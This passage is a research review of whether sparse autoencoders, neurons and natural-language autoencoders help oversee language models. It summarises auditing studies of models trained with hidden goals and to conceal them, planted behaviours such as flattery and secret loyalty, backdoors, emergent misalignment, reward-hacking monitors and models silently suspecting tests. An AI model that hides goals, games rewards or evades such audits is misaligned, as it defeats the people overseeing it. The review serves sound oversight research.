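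An SAE design that improves on another in one respect can still have a weakness that the other lacks or has to a lesser degree. In Zhang and Wang's ranking test, the most active latents scored 1.1 percentage points below the rest in standard SAEs, 5.1 points below in TopK SAEs, and 5.9 points below in BatchTopK SAEs.

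## Do separated features help auditors and monitors?

Imperfect latents would still be useful if they helped overseers do their jobs better. Researchers have tested this by comparing classifiers built on latents with classifiers built on raw activations, and by having auditors investigate the same model with and without an SAE. SAEs have done poorly when the overseer already knows what to look for. They seem to do better in searches for something unknown, but much of the evidence for this comes from case studies without a controlled comparison.

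### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran their harmful-intent experiment, published in March 2025, on Gemma 2 9B, a chat model from Google. They expected SAE latents to help a classifier recognise harmful prompts unlike those in its training data. They reasoned that a classifier limited to a few latents should rely on central concepts such as danger or violence, while a dense probe, which puts a weight on every number in the activation vector, can more easily pick up accidental patterns.

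The training set of 4,046 prompts combined harmful requests from one public collection with harmless ones from another. To make the task harder, the researchers added jailbreaks, texts meant to trick a model into complying, to some of the harmful prompts. They also put harmful-looking text inside innocent requests, such as requests only to count the words in it. Another 3,850 prompts from other collections tested generalization. They included new jailbreaks and new kinds of innocent request, such as repeating a text in capital letters.

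The scores are areas under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The dense linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. No single latent fitted even the training prompts well. Classifiers with about 20 latents handled familiar prompts almost perfectly but did distinctly worse than the dense probe on unfamiliar ones, where the researchers had predicted they would do better. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

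The SAE causes part of the problem by discarding information. When Smith and colleagues trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, its score fell by only 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. They also suggest that the dictionary may lack some relevant concepts, or that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts even in a perfect dictionary. An SAE may also represent accidental patterns as clearly as important ones, in which case limiting the number of latents would not make a classifier more likely to use the important ones. A person could still read the chosen latents and delete those that look accidental.

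The experiment shows that SAE classifiers can do worse than a dense probe, but the dense probe's score of 0.999 left an SAE almost no room to do better. Smith and colleagues mention a similar result on another task, in which Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) also describes a real-time monitor that uses probes to detect when AI agents earn their rewards by cheating.

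### Scarce labels, wrong labels and changed data

Separated features should help a classifier most when labelled examples are scarce. Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE classifiers under this and other difficult conditions on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline made the front page. For each task, they tuned five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network, chose the one with the best validation score, and applied it to the test data. They then repeated the procedure with SAE classifiers among the options. Any rise in the test score is the benefit of adding SAEs to a set of good existing methods.

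With up to 1,024 training examples per task, the practitioner picked an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Adding an option can lower the test score because a method sometimes does best on validation data by luck. Adding SAE classifiers also brought no meaningful average gain when training sets were as small as two examples or when classes were unbalanced. Wrong labels would also corrupt the validation scores, so Kantamneni and colleagues tested that case by comparing one SAE classifier directly with logistic regression, and the SAE classifier showed no advantage.

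This seems to conflict with the simulation by Lachapelle and colleagues, in which separated codes clearly helped when examples were very scarce. But their simulation could supply cleanly separated factors, while an SAE latent often only approximates the concept a classifier needs. For the task of detecting the phrase "living room" in a sentence, Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent labelled as tracking mentions of living rooms that scored 0.99. It scored 0.64 on French translations of the sentences because it does not activate on the French phrase. An overseer who trusted the label would have expected the latent to work in both languages.

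Because the classifiers were readable, the researchers could also try to repair them. A language model read the descriptions of eight latents for a task and ranked them by relevance, and the researchers dropped the ones that looked accidental. On two tasks this raised the score on changed data by 0.024 and 0.052. The change of data had lowered the scores by far more than that, so accidental latents were not the main problem.

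In one of their experiments, the measured advantage of SAEs depended heavily on the baseline. Most of their classifiers use only the activations at the last token of a text, but evidence may be anywhere in it. With an SAE, one can take each latent's maximum over all the tokens. This works badly with raw activations, because taking the maximum of each number separately makes sense only if each number has its own meaning. Being able to use maxima is a real benefit of separated features, and it raised the share of tasks on which SAE classifiers won from 2.2% to 19.6%. When the researchers added a stronger baseline, a probe that learns which tokens deserve attention, that share fell to 8.7%.

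These baselines are strong, and a single unlucky task is unlikely to explain the result. But Kantamneni and colleagues concede that even a model's true features might give a classifier only a mild advantage, and Marks made a similar argument about the harmful-intent experiment.

### Finding flaws in a data set

The same two projects produced the best practical argument for SAEs. In an early version of their experiment, Smith and colleagues looked for the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, and one of them seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless prompts included questions, but the harmful ones were all instructions, so a classifier could have done well by detecting questions. The researchers corrected the data. They doubt they would have noticed the flaw with probes alone, unless they had read through the prompts themselves.

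This also complicates the comparison with dense probes. Without the correction, the dense probe would presumably have learned the question-mark shortcut too and generalized worse, so its near-perfect score is partly due to the method it outperformed.

Smith and colleagues ran no baseline for this use, but Kantamneni and colleagues ran one for similar findings. In a data set of human and ChatGPT writing, a latent that mostly responds to punctuation separated the two with a score of 0.82. The reason was trivial, since the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The researchers then ran an ordinary logistic regression classifier for the same task over 2.8 million tokens of general text. It was most active on punctuation, which would have led them to the same discovery.

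Another latent exposed errors in a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models marked 25% of a sample of the labels as wrong. Logistic regression could also find the mislabelled sentences, but the single latent agreed with the corrected labels on them considerably more often. This is probably because the SAE is trained without the labels, so its latents cannot learn the labels' mistakes.

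An SAE may still be the more convenient tool. Public websites already describe its latents, and it can show several separate patterns where a probe gives one combined direction. Smith and colleagues point out that the SAE needn't come from the model being monitored, because the flaws are in the data. Used this way, an SAE helps someone prepare a monitor, but it tells an overseer little about what is happening inside the monitored model.

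### Known and unknown concepts

In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) try to reconcile the good and bad results for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They argue that SAEs tend to do worse than other methods when researchers name a concept in advance and then try to detect or change it, but can be useful when nobody knows which concept matters.

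The experiments on harmful intent and on the 113 tasks fit this account well. The discoveries in data sets fit it only partly, because Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced their own with probes. But probes need labels of some kind, which both data sets had. An auditor looking for a model's hidden goal has no labels for it, so auditing is a fairer test of whether SAEs are good at discovery.

### The auditing game

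Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, giving a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden goal and asking four teams to find it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe how the model acquired the goal in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The model first trained on invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. According to the documents, reward models share 52 biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

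The four teams had up to three days. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden goal, using SAEs among other techniques. The fourth could only converse with the model, and it failed. This shows that auditors with deep access can succeed, but not how much the SAEs contributed, because the successful teams could also search the training data and no team had the same access without SAEs.

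Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe later work in which AI agents took the place of the human teams. The agents could solve the case with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the documents about the Oxford study. The SAE may therefore have served mainly as a search engine for incriminating documents. A developer auditing its own model can search those documents directly, but an outside auditor may have neither the documents nor an SAE trained on them.

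### A benchmark of 56 models

A single planted goal is a narrow test. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 sets of tools on 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a particular country. The researchers planted every behaviour in two ways, through example conversations and through documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and submitted ten guesses, succeeding if any of them matched the planted behaviour.

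The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% of the time with the best tool. That tool had another language model write many varied text openings, which the model under investigation then continued outside the usual chat format. SAEs gave little benefit on any kind of model.

Some other methods that use a model's internals did help. On models that had learned from documents and were trained less strongly against confessing, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. The comparison is fair to SAEs because the baseline is the same agent without the tool and the competing tools are good.

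The SAE tool took its latents from 50 generic prompts, so it may have missed the latents for behaviours that appear only in special circumstances. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent, which sometimes ignored the tool, failed to tell useful evidence from noise, or did not use the evidence to form a guess. A more capable agent than Haiku 4.5, a small model, might make better use of the same latents.

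Conversation-based tools may not keep their lead. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, expects models' outputs and written reasoning to reveal less as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. This is a reason to want tools that read activations, though not to favour SAEs over other tools of that kind.

### Describing activations in words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published one such tool in May 2026. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, makes activations readable without splitting them into features. It consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a single activation vector h and writes a short text z about it. The reconstructor receives only the text and tries to recover the vector. Training minimizes the average squared error

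‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The text plays the part that the list of active latents plays in an SAE, but the verbalizer has no fixed dictionary and can write anything that fits in fewer than 500 tokens.

A verbalizer that starts as a plain copy of the model writes nonsense, because a language model has never received an activation vector as an input. The researchers therefore begin with activations from passages of ordinary text and another model's summaries of those passages. They train the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. After this training, the reconstructions explain 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations.

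The second stage trains the verbalizer with reinforcement learning, giving it a higher reward when the reconstructor recovers the vector more accurately from its text. The reconstructor keeps learning from the same texts. The share of variance explained rises to 60–80%.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructor did almost as well as before, so the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

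A bigger problem is that NLAs confabulate, stating false details as fact. For example, an NLA wrongly described a text about Korean historical records as mentioning a particular chronicle. Such errors are common, and further training did not reduce them. Claims are more reliable when they concern general themes rather than specifics, or when they recur across neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could establish this only for claims about the input text, which anyone can check. Auditors care more about what the model believes or intends, and nobody can check claims about that in the same way.

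### NLAs on the hidden-goal model

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then returned to the model from the auditing game. They trained an NLA and an SAE on general text that excluded the invented documents, and gave agents different combinations of tools. An agent succeeded if it established that the model had learned that its odd habits were documented biases of reward models.

| Training data the agent could search | Did an SAE help? | Did an NLA help? |
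|---|---|---|
| None | No | Yes |
| Only the text from the first stage of training | Not reliably | No, as searching worked well by itself |
| All of it | No | Yes |

In a typical success without training data, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then read the NLA's descriptions of the reply. Some of them mentioned known reward-model biases. The SAE had a latent for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connects the biases, so here the readable descriptions gave the agent information that the separated features did not. But NLAs did not help agents find more of the individual biases.

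The baselines are good, since every agent had the same basic abilities and some could search the documents directly. But the NLA had an advantage over the SAE because its two halves began as copies of the suspect model, so they already held whatever that model had learned from the documents. The choice of layer also mattered, as the output of NLAs trained on a later layer referred to specific biases but not to reward models. The test also covered only one model with one planted goal.

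Anthropic has used NLAs on models it was about to release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a non-native English speaker, often before the prompt gave a good reason to. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, with prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. They confirmed the cause from the data, but the case includes no comparison with an auditor working without an NLA.

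In another case from the same audit, SAE features served as a check on the NLA. A rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum, but the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The NLA output suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand. An analysis built on SAE features supported this, because features for "ends with 91" were active before the calculator replied. NLA outputs are quick to read but often wrong in detail, so it helps to have a second method that doesn't generate text.

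NLAs can also act as a rough monitor for things a model doesn't say. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. It flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never voiced suspicion. The researchers did not compare the NLA with a linear probe, and they acknowledge that a probe might work too.

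### Behaviours that nobody planted

Planted goals may be unusually easy to read from activations, because researchers create them by training a model narrowly on one theme. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked instead for odd behaviour in replies to prompts drawn mostly from real user conversations. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code and gave the wrong range for a random number in 26 of 30 attempts. The parameter names "max" and "min" had misled it. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30 attempts.

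They built a prediction test from thousands of such experiments. An AI agent read a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, then estimated the probability that the change would alter the behaviour. Some agents could also consult an SAE, an NLA or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. An agent with an SAE could see descriptions of the 15 most active latents at each of up to 32 tokens, and could query the SAE up to five times.

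None of the three tools improved on the agent that saw only the conversation. The result held for two models under study and for predictors from three companies. It also held after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to find better prompts and settings for each tool. Three of the researchers had worked on NLAs, so they had no obvious reason to understate the tools' value.

The tools changed the agents' answers, but they helped roughly as often as they misled. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the concept in the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. For changes that did alter the behaviour, NLA descriptions explicitly linked the two as cause and effect in only 0.6% of cases. An agent given a list of what is present in a model's activations still has to guess which items matter.

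That weakness might not apply to every use of separated features. Karvonen and colleagues let the agents read activations but not change them, since an agent that could intervene would come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. An auditor with access to the model can switch off a latent and observe the effect, and can easily try a new prompt instead of predicting what it would do. The test is best read as evidence that these tools add little to a careful reading of the conversation when the behaviour is already visible there.

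### Plain neurons

Another challenge to SAEs comes from work that seeks readable units without a dictionary. Most interpretability researchers gave up on single neurons because so many are polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue that researchers should have judged neurons by what they output rather than by what activates them. When a neuron is active, it adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the activations that later layers read. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds the token "John", for John the Ripper and for the fourth Gospel. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

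Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, reached a similar view in the same month. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of a large model's neurons. A judge using these descriptions could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage. But the comparison passages were random text, which made the test easy. A passage about Colorado is much easier to tell from random text than from a passage about Utah.

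*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tests neurons on oversight tasks. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, without any labelled examples. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did. Classifiers trained on labelled examples, a strong baseline, usually did better still. This matches the result for SAEs, which also do worse than trained classifiers when an overseer has labels. Unlike SAEs, though, neurons need no extra training.

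For auditing, Shone and Dunlap compared every neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They tested models with planted backdoors, which make them misbehave only when a trigger appears, and models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training. The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. They mention no rival method for this result in their summary, so it is weaker evidence than the detection result. The method also needs a copy of the model from before the suspicious training, which a developer has but an outside auditor may not.

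If these findings hold up, they count against learned dictionaries more than against separated features. A neuron that reliably adds "John" is a readable unit that the model uses directly, so an auditor has less reason to worry that it is a product of the extraction method. But the neuron results are only weeks old, and nobody has shown that auditors find hidden goals more often with neurons than with the conversation-based tools that did best on AuditBench.

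## Do separated features make behaviour easier to steer or edit?

SAE latents can steer a model, but prompting usually works better, and the SAEs with the most readable latents don't reliably steer best. Reading the latents has done most to help people change a model's behaviour when no available data distinguished the wanted behaviour from the unwanted one.

### Steering with one latent

Steering with an SAE latent adds a multiple of its decoder direction to the activations, which Wang and colleagues write as

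x_steer = x + (αm)v

where x is the activation vector at one layer, v is the latent's decoder direction with length one, and m sets the scale, for example as the latent's highest activation. The developer chooses α. If a "cake" latent reaches at most 20 and α is 0.5, the activations move 10 units in the cake direction.

Separation should make it easier to edit one feature without changing others. In the code rotated by 45 degrees, raising the second coordinate by 1 raises both position and brightness by 0.71. In the separated code, a developer can change position without changing brightness. They can also do this in the rotated code by moving along (0.71, 0.71), but they have to know that direction first.

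An SAE provides thousands of candidate directions without labelled examples. A developer who has labels can instead use the difference in means, such as the average activation on texts about cake minus the average on other texts. This direction also captures any other difference between the two sets. If the cake texts are more cheerful, the steered model will become more cheerful too. A latent that tracked only cake would avoid this side effect.

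### Comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) tested whether SAEs have this advantage in practice. It took 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models from published descriptions of SAE latents. For methods that need labels, another language model wrote 144 training examples per concept.

Each method then had to make the model include the concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. A language-model judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for the presence of the concept (C), for following the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean, 3/(1/C + 1/I + 1/F), which is zero if any of the three is zero, so an answer that is full of the concept but ignores the instruction scores zero. The researchers also tested how well most of the methods detected the concept in a text.

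| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen by detection on labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

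Prompting did best by a wide margin. ReFT-r1 also steers along a single direction, so the poor SAE scores do not reflect a general failure of single-direction steering. The last two rows show that a direction can be very good for detecting a concept but bad for producing it. Choosing latents that detected the concept better did not improve steering.

Stronger steering also made every method worse at following instructions, so a developer cannot make up for a weak direction by pushing harder.

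Wu and colleagues attribute the SAEs' poor results partly to the feature descriptions, which often name individual words and miss broader ideas. If a description is wrong, the judge looks for the wrong concept. Prompting also has an advantage because developers train chat models to follow instructions. It is still the right baseline for an overseer who can ask for the behaviour they want, though a prompt may fail against a user trying to get around it.

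### What activates a latent and what it promotes

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) replied that the problem was the choice of latents. They distinguish input features, which track patterns in the text a model reads, from output features, which change the text it produces. One latent in Gemma 2 was active on the word "primary". When they amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school", as though continuing from "primary". Amplifying another latent, which promotes the word "hair", produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

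To find output features, Arad and colleagues first list the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder direction most favours. They then amplify the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and look at the highest-ranked of those tokens. They calculate

P = (1 − r/V) · p

where r is the token's rank among the model's predictions, V is the size of the vocabulary and p is the token's probability. The output score is P with the latent amplified minus P without it. For a highly ranked token the first factor is close to 1, so the score is roughly the gain in probability. Few latents had both a high output score and a high score as input features. Input features were most common in early layers and output features in late ones.

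Arad and colleagues tested steering on AxBench's concepts for the larger Gemma model, using only latents with an output score of at least 0.1. These latents had steering scores of 0.546 at one layer and 0.470 at the other. AxBench had reported 0.191 and 0.140, so Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement. However, their own rerun without the filter scored 0.293 and 0.387, perhaps because they drew different instructions or because the judge is unstable. Compared with that rerun, the filter raised the scores by 86% and 21%. The filtered latents came close to LoRA, which scored 0.602 and 0.580, but stayed far below prompting, which scored about 1.07.

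The filter also discards concepts, so the SAE's average covers only concepts with a latent that can steer, while the scores for LoRA and prompting cover all of them. The concept a developer needs may be among those discarded.

Even so, the distinction explains why a correct description of a latent can be a poor guide to steering. Most descriptions cover what the latent detects, not what it promotes. Shone and Dunlap similarly argue for reading plain neurons by their outputs.

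### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

In October 2025, Wang and colleagues directly tested the link between interpretability and steering. They trained 90 SAEs, one for every combination of three language models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored each SAE on automated interpretability and then on AxBench-style steering, using 100 of its described latents.

Kendall's rank correlation between the interpretability and steering rankings of the 90 SAEs was 0.30, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. This correlation is the share of pairs in which the more interpretable SAE also steers better, minus the share in which it steers worse, with an adjustment for ties. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of the 4,005 pairs and worse in about 35%.

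| SAEs compared | Rank correlation | Pairs in which the more interpretable SAE steers better |
|---|---|---|
| All 90 | 0.30 | 65% |
| About 50 active latents per token | 0.54 | 77% |
| About 80 | 0.35 | 68% |
| About 160 | 0.18 | 59% |
| About 320 | 0.18 | 59% |
| About 520 | −0.22 | 39% |
| About 820 | −0.05 | 48% |
| All 90, using only the best steering latents | 0.08 | 54% |

The link was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, but the estimates are imprecise because each sparsity level includes only 15 SAEs. The interval for the 0.54 figure runs from 0.16 to 0.87, and neither negative value is distinguishable from zero.

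For the last row, Wang and colleagues chose latents by their effect on the model's confidence. They amplified one latent at a time and measured the change in −log p, where p is the probability of the most likely next token. Latents that caused a large change in either direction were candidates for steering. Selecting from these raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma 2 2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen 2.5 3B, and from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma 2 9B. The researchers tried several subsets for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, which may exaggerate the gain. Selecting latents by Arad and colleagues' output score also raised the average, to 0.233, 0.292 and 0.255 respectively.

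When each SAE used its best steering latents, its interpretability score barely predicted how well it steered. This correlation compares whole SAEs, so we can't infer from it whether the more interpretable latents within one SAE are better or worse for steering.

Noise in the interpretability scores also tends to weaken the overall correlation. But an inaccurate description can lower both the interpretability score and the steering score, because the steering judge checks for the concept named in the description. Some of the 0.30 correlation may therefore reflect better descriptions rather than cleaner latents.

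### Better labels for the same latents

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) improved steering by changing how they labelled the latents. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites whose users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They matched each tag with latents that were often active in posts with that tag and rarely active in others. After filtering by output score, they kept the 50 best matches for each site.

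At several sites, the chosen latents steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, but not as well as prompting. Dropping the output-score filter made only a modest difference, so latents picked for a close match to a human label could mostly produce the topic too. This result is more favourable to readability than Wang and colleagues' result.

The comparison with LoRA is uneven, however, because LoRA was scored on AxBench's concepts, which are probably harder than the new labels. Prompting also scored higher on the new labels than on AxBench's. But when the judge rated only the presence of the concept, SAE steering scored nearly as high as prompting, so easier labels are unlikely to explain the whole improvement. The method also loses one advantage of SAEs because it needs labelled texts, although one tagged collection can label many latents at once.

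Jørgensen and Hansen found that sparsity made little difference to how well SAEs steer. They contrast this with Wang and colleagues' finding that sparsity affects how well interpretability predicts steering, but the two findings are compatible because they are about different things.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the latents whose activity correlates best with a behaviour are often not the best ones for steering it. It suggests also using latents that point in similar directions to the selected ones, since an SAE may have split one concept among several latents.

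Single latents can sometimes control broad behaviour. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it behave harmfully in unrelated situations. The training strengthened latents related to sarcasm, deception and characters used in jailbreaks. Steering individual latents produced misaligned behaviour at rates of up to 62% in normal models and returned misaligned models almost to normal. The latents' descriptions also suggest what kind of change the training made.

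### Removing a classifier's reliance on gender

The clearest case for reading features before an edit comes from an older paper, *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). Marks, Rager and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the labels as well as profession did, and the classifier relied mostly on gender.

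No method can determine from these labels alone which distinction the developer wants. Marks and colleagues instead estimated how much the classifier's output would change if they set each SAE feature to zero. They found a circuit of 67 features with a substantial effect. They then read the passages that activated each feature and the tokens it promoted, judged 55 irrelevant to profession, and switched those off.

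They tested the result on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so the ideal is 50%.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features removed, chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
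| 55 features removed, chosen by reading | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The table distinguishes the benefit of separating features from the benefit of being able to interpret them. Using gender labels to choose features worked better than using them to choose the same number of neurons. Neither method required anyone to interpret the features or neurons, which suggests that separation itself made the edit cleaner. When people chose features by reading them instead of using the labels, accuracy did not fall. Marks and colleagues had planned to choose neurons by reading too, but gave up because almost none were interpretable.

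The experiment is limited as evidence for oversight because the researchers designed the data around gender and so had a good idea of what they might find, although the method doesn't require this knowledge. A developer who already suspects gender could also collect labelled text from elsewhere and use it to erase the gender direction, but the comparison doesn't include that option. Reading the features would be harder to replace if nobody had guessed which unwanted signal the classifier used.

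### Removing concepts during training

A developer can also remove a concept while a model is learning, so that training cannot rely on it. Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning for this purpose in 2025. If v is a concept's direction with length one, removing it from an activation x gives

x − (x · v)v

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a method that removes labelled concept directions from the activations during fine-tuning. According to Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Casademunt and colleagues used SAEs in this way to suppress unintended lessons such as gender bias. Interpretability matters here because someone has to recognise a direction as the unwanted concept before training can exclude it.

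*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* proposes a method that finds the direction from the changes fine-tuning makes to the model's weights, without needing a labelled concept. The method removes only the false association and leaves the concept available. This is an advantage over deleting the concept, because a nurse's gender might be irrelevant to her profession but matter in a question about her health.

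Mu and Chen applied SAE-based removal to models that predict from hospital discharge notes whether a patient will die within 30 days. Such models can learn from templates and formatting that are unrelated to the patient's health. A language model, rather than a person, interpreted the latents. The researchers suppressed a latent only if the language model labelled it a formatting or anonymisation artefact unrelated to mortality in all three separate readings.

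With TopK SAEs, this gave a higher AUC than ordinary fine-tuning for three of four combinations of model and layer, by 0.007 to 0.026. Ordinary fine-tuning was slightly better in the fourth. Deleting the artefacts from the text was nearly as good in one case (an AUC of 0.855 compared with 0.858) but less consistent overall.

The meaning of the latents seemed to matter. Suppressing artefact latents improved the predictions, while suppressing the same number of mortality-related latents made them worse. A random set of latents would have been a stricter control, since removing relevant information should do harm. Mu and Chen acknowledge that apparent artefacts may carry valid clinical information and that clinicians should check the labels. All the notes came from one institution, so the experiment doesn't show that the edited models would do better at another hospital.

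In other cases, the readability of the edited features mattered less than when they were edited or whether they caused the behaviour. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) studied a model that had picked up a behaviour from training texts that warned against it. Holding four latents at zero while the model ran left the behaviour at 88%, but fine-tuning the model with them held at zero reduced it to 0%. The paper's explanation is that other pathways compensate when the latents are switched off. Amplifying the latents had no significant effect either, so they may have tracked the situation without causing the behaviour.

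*BLOCK-EM* (2026) selected a small set of latents by their causal role in emergent misalignment, then penalised the model during fine-tuning for moving away from the original model along them. This suppressed the misalignment while still letting the model learn the intended task, and the same latents worked for several kinds of training data. With longer training, however, the misalignment could return through a mechanism outside the blocked latents, so interpreting those latents correctly would not have prevented it.

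### When reading helps an edit

If developers can test for the result they want, a latent's causal effect is a better guide than its interpretation. To make a model write about baseball, for example, they can steer with a latent and check the text. Interpreting latents first may narrow the search, but for simple concepts it reduces the work only slightly, because Arad and colleagues' output score requires only one run of the model per latent.

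Understanding what features represent matters more when two explanations fit all the available data and only one is acceptable. Switching off either the gender features or the profession features would change the classifier's answers, and the developer cannot determine from causal effect alone which change is right. Marks and colleagues therefore used causal effect to reduce the circuit to 67 features and human judgement to choose among them. A developer making this kind of edit needs to know both what a feature represents and whether it affects the answers, since switching off a feature with no effect is useless, and an influential feature that nobody understands may be one the model should keep.

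## What does readability cost, and must it cost anything?

Separated features rarely improve a model's performance, so the case for them depends on whether their benefits to overseers outweigh their drawbacks. Who bears those drawbacks depends on how people obtain the features. If developers build separation in during training, the model may predict worse or need more computing power, which affects its users too. If someone instead extracts features from a finished model, as with a sparse autoencoder, the model works as before, but the overseer needs extra computing power and loses whatever information the extraction leaves out.

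### Why separation should cost something

The toy layer with two neurons and three concepts (cake, French text and legal wording) shows why we should expect building in separation to reduce task performance. Suppose each concept is present independently with probability p, always has strength 1 when present, and later layers depend on all three strengths.

If each neuron represents one concept, the layer stores two concepts perfectly and loses the third. The best constant guess for the lost concept is p, which gives an average squared error of p(1 − p).

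The layer can instead use three directions 120 degrees apart, with later layers treating negative readings as zero. A concept that appears alone then causes no error. If two appear together, each reads 0.5 instead of 1, for a total squared error of 0.5. If all three appear, they cancel out and the error is 3. The average is

3p²(1 − p) × 0.5 + p³ × 3 = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

| Probability of each concept | Error with one concept per neuron | Error with overlapping directions |
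|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.017 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.00015 |

Overlapping directions give the smaller error when p is below one third. Most concepts are much rarer than that in ordinary text, so training for accurate prediction should favour superposition, and forbidding it should make predictions worse. A developer could avoid the extra error by adding a third neuron, but a larger network costs more to train and run.

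This argument assumes that a network has more useful features than neurons and fits them in by giving unrelated features overlapping directions. Researchers at Goodfire now dispute the second assumption.

### Softmax linear units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to build separation in by changing one step of a transformer. Ordinary transformers apply an activation function to each neuron separately. The replacement, SoLU, makes the neurons in a layer compete:

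SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

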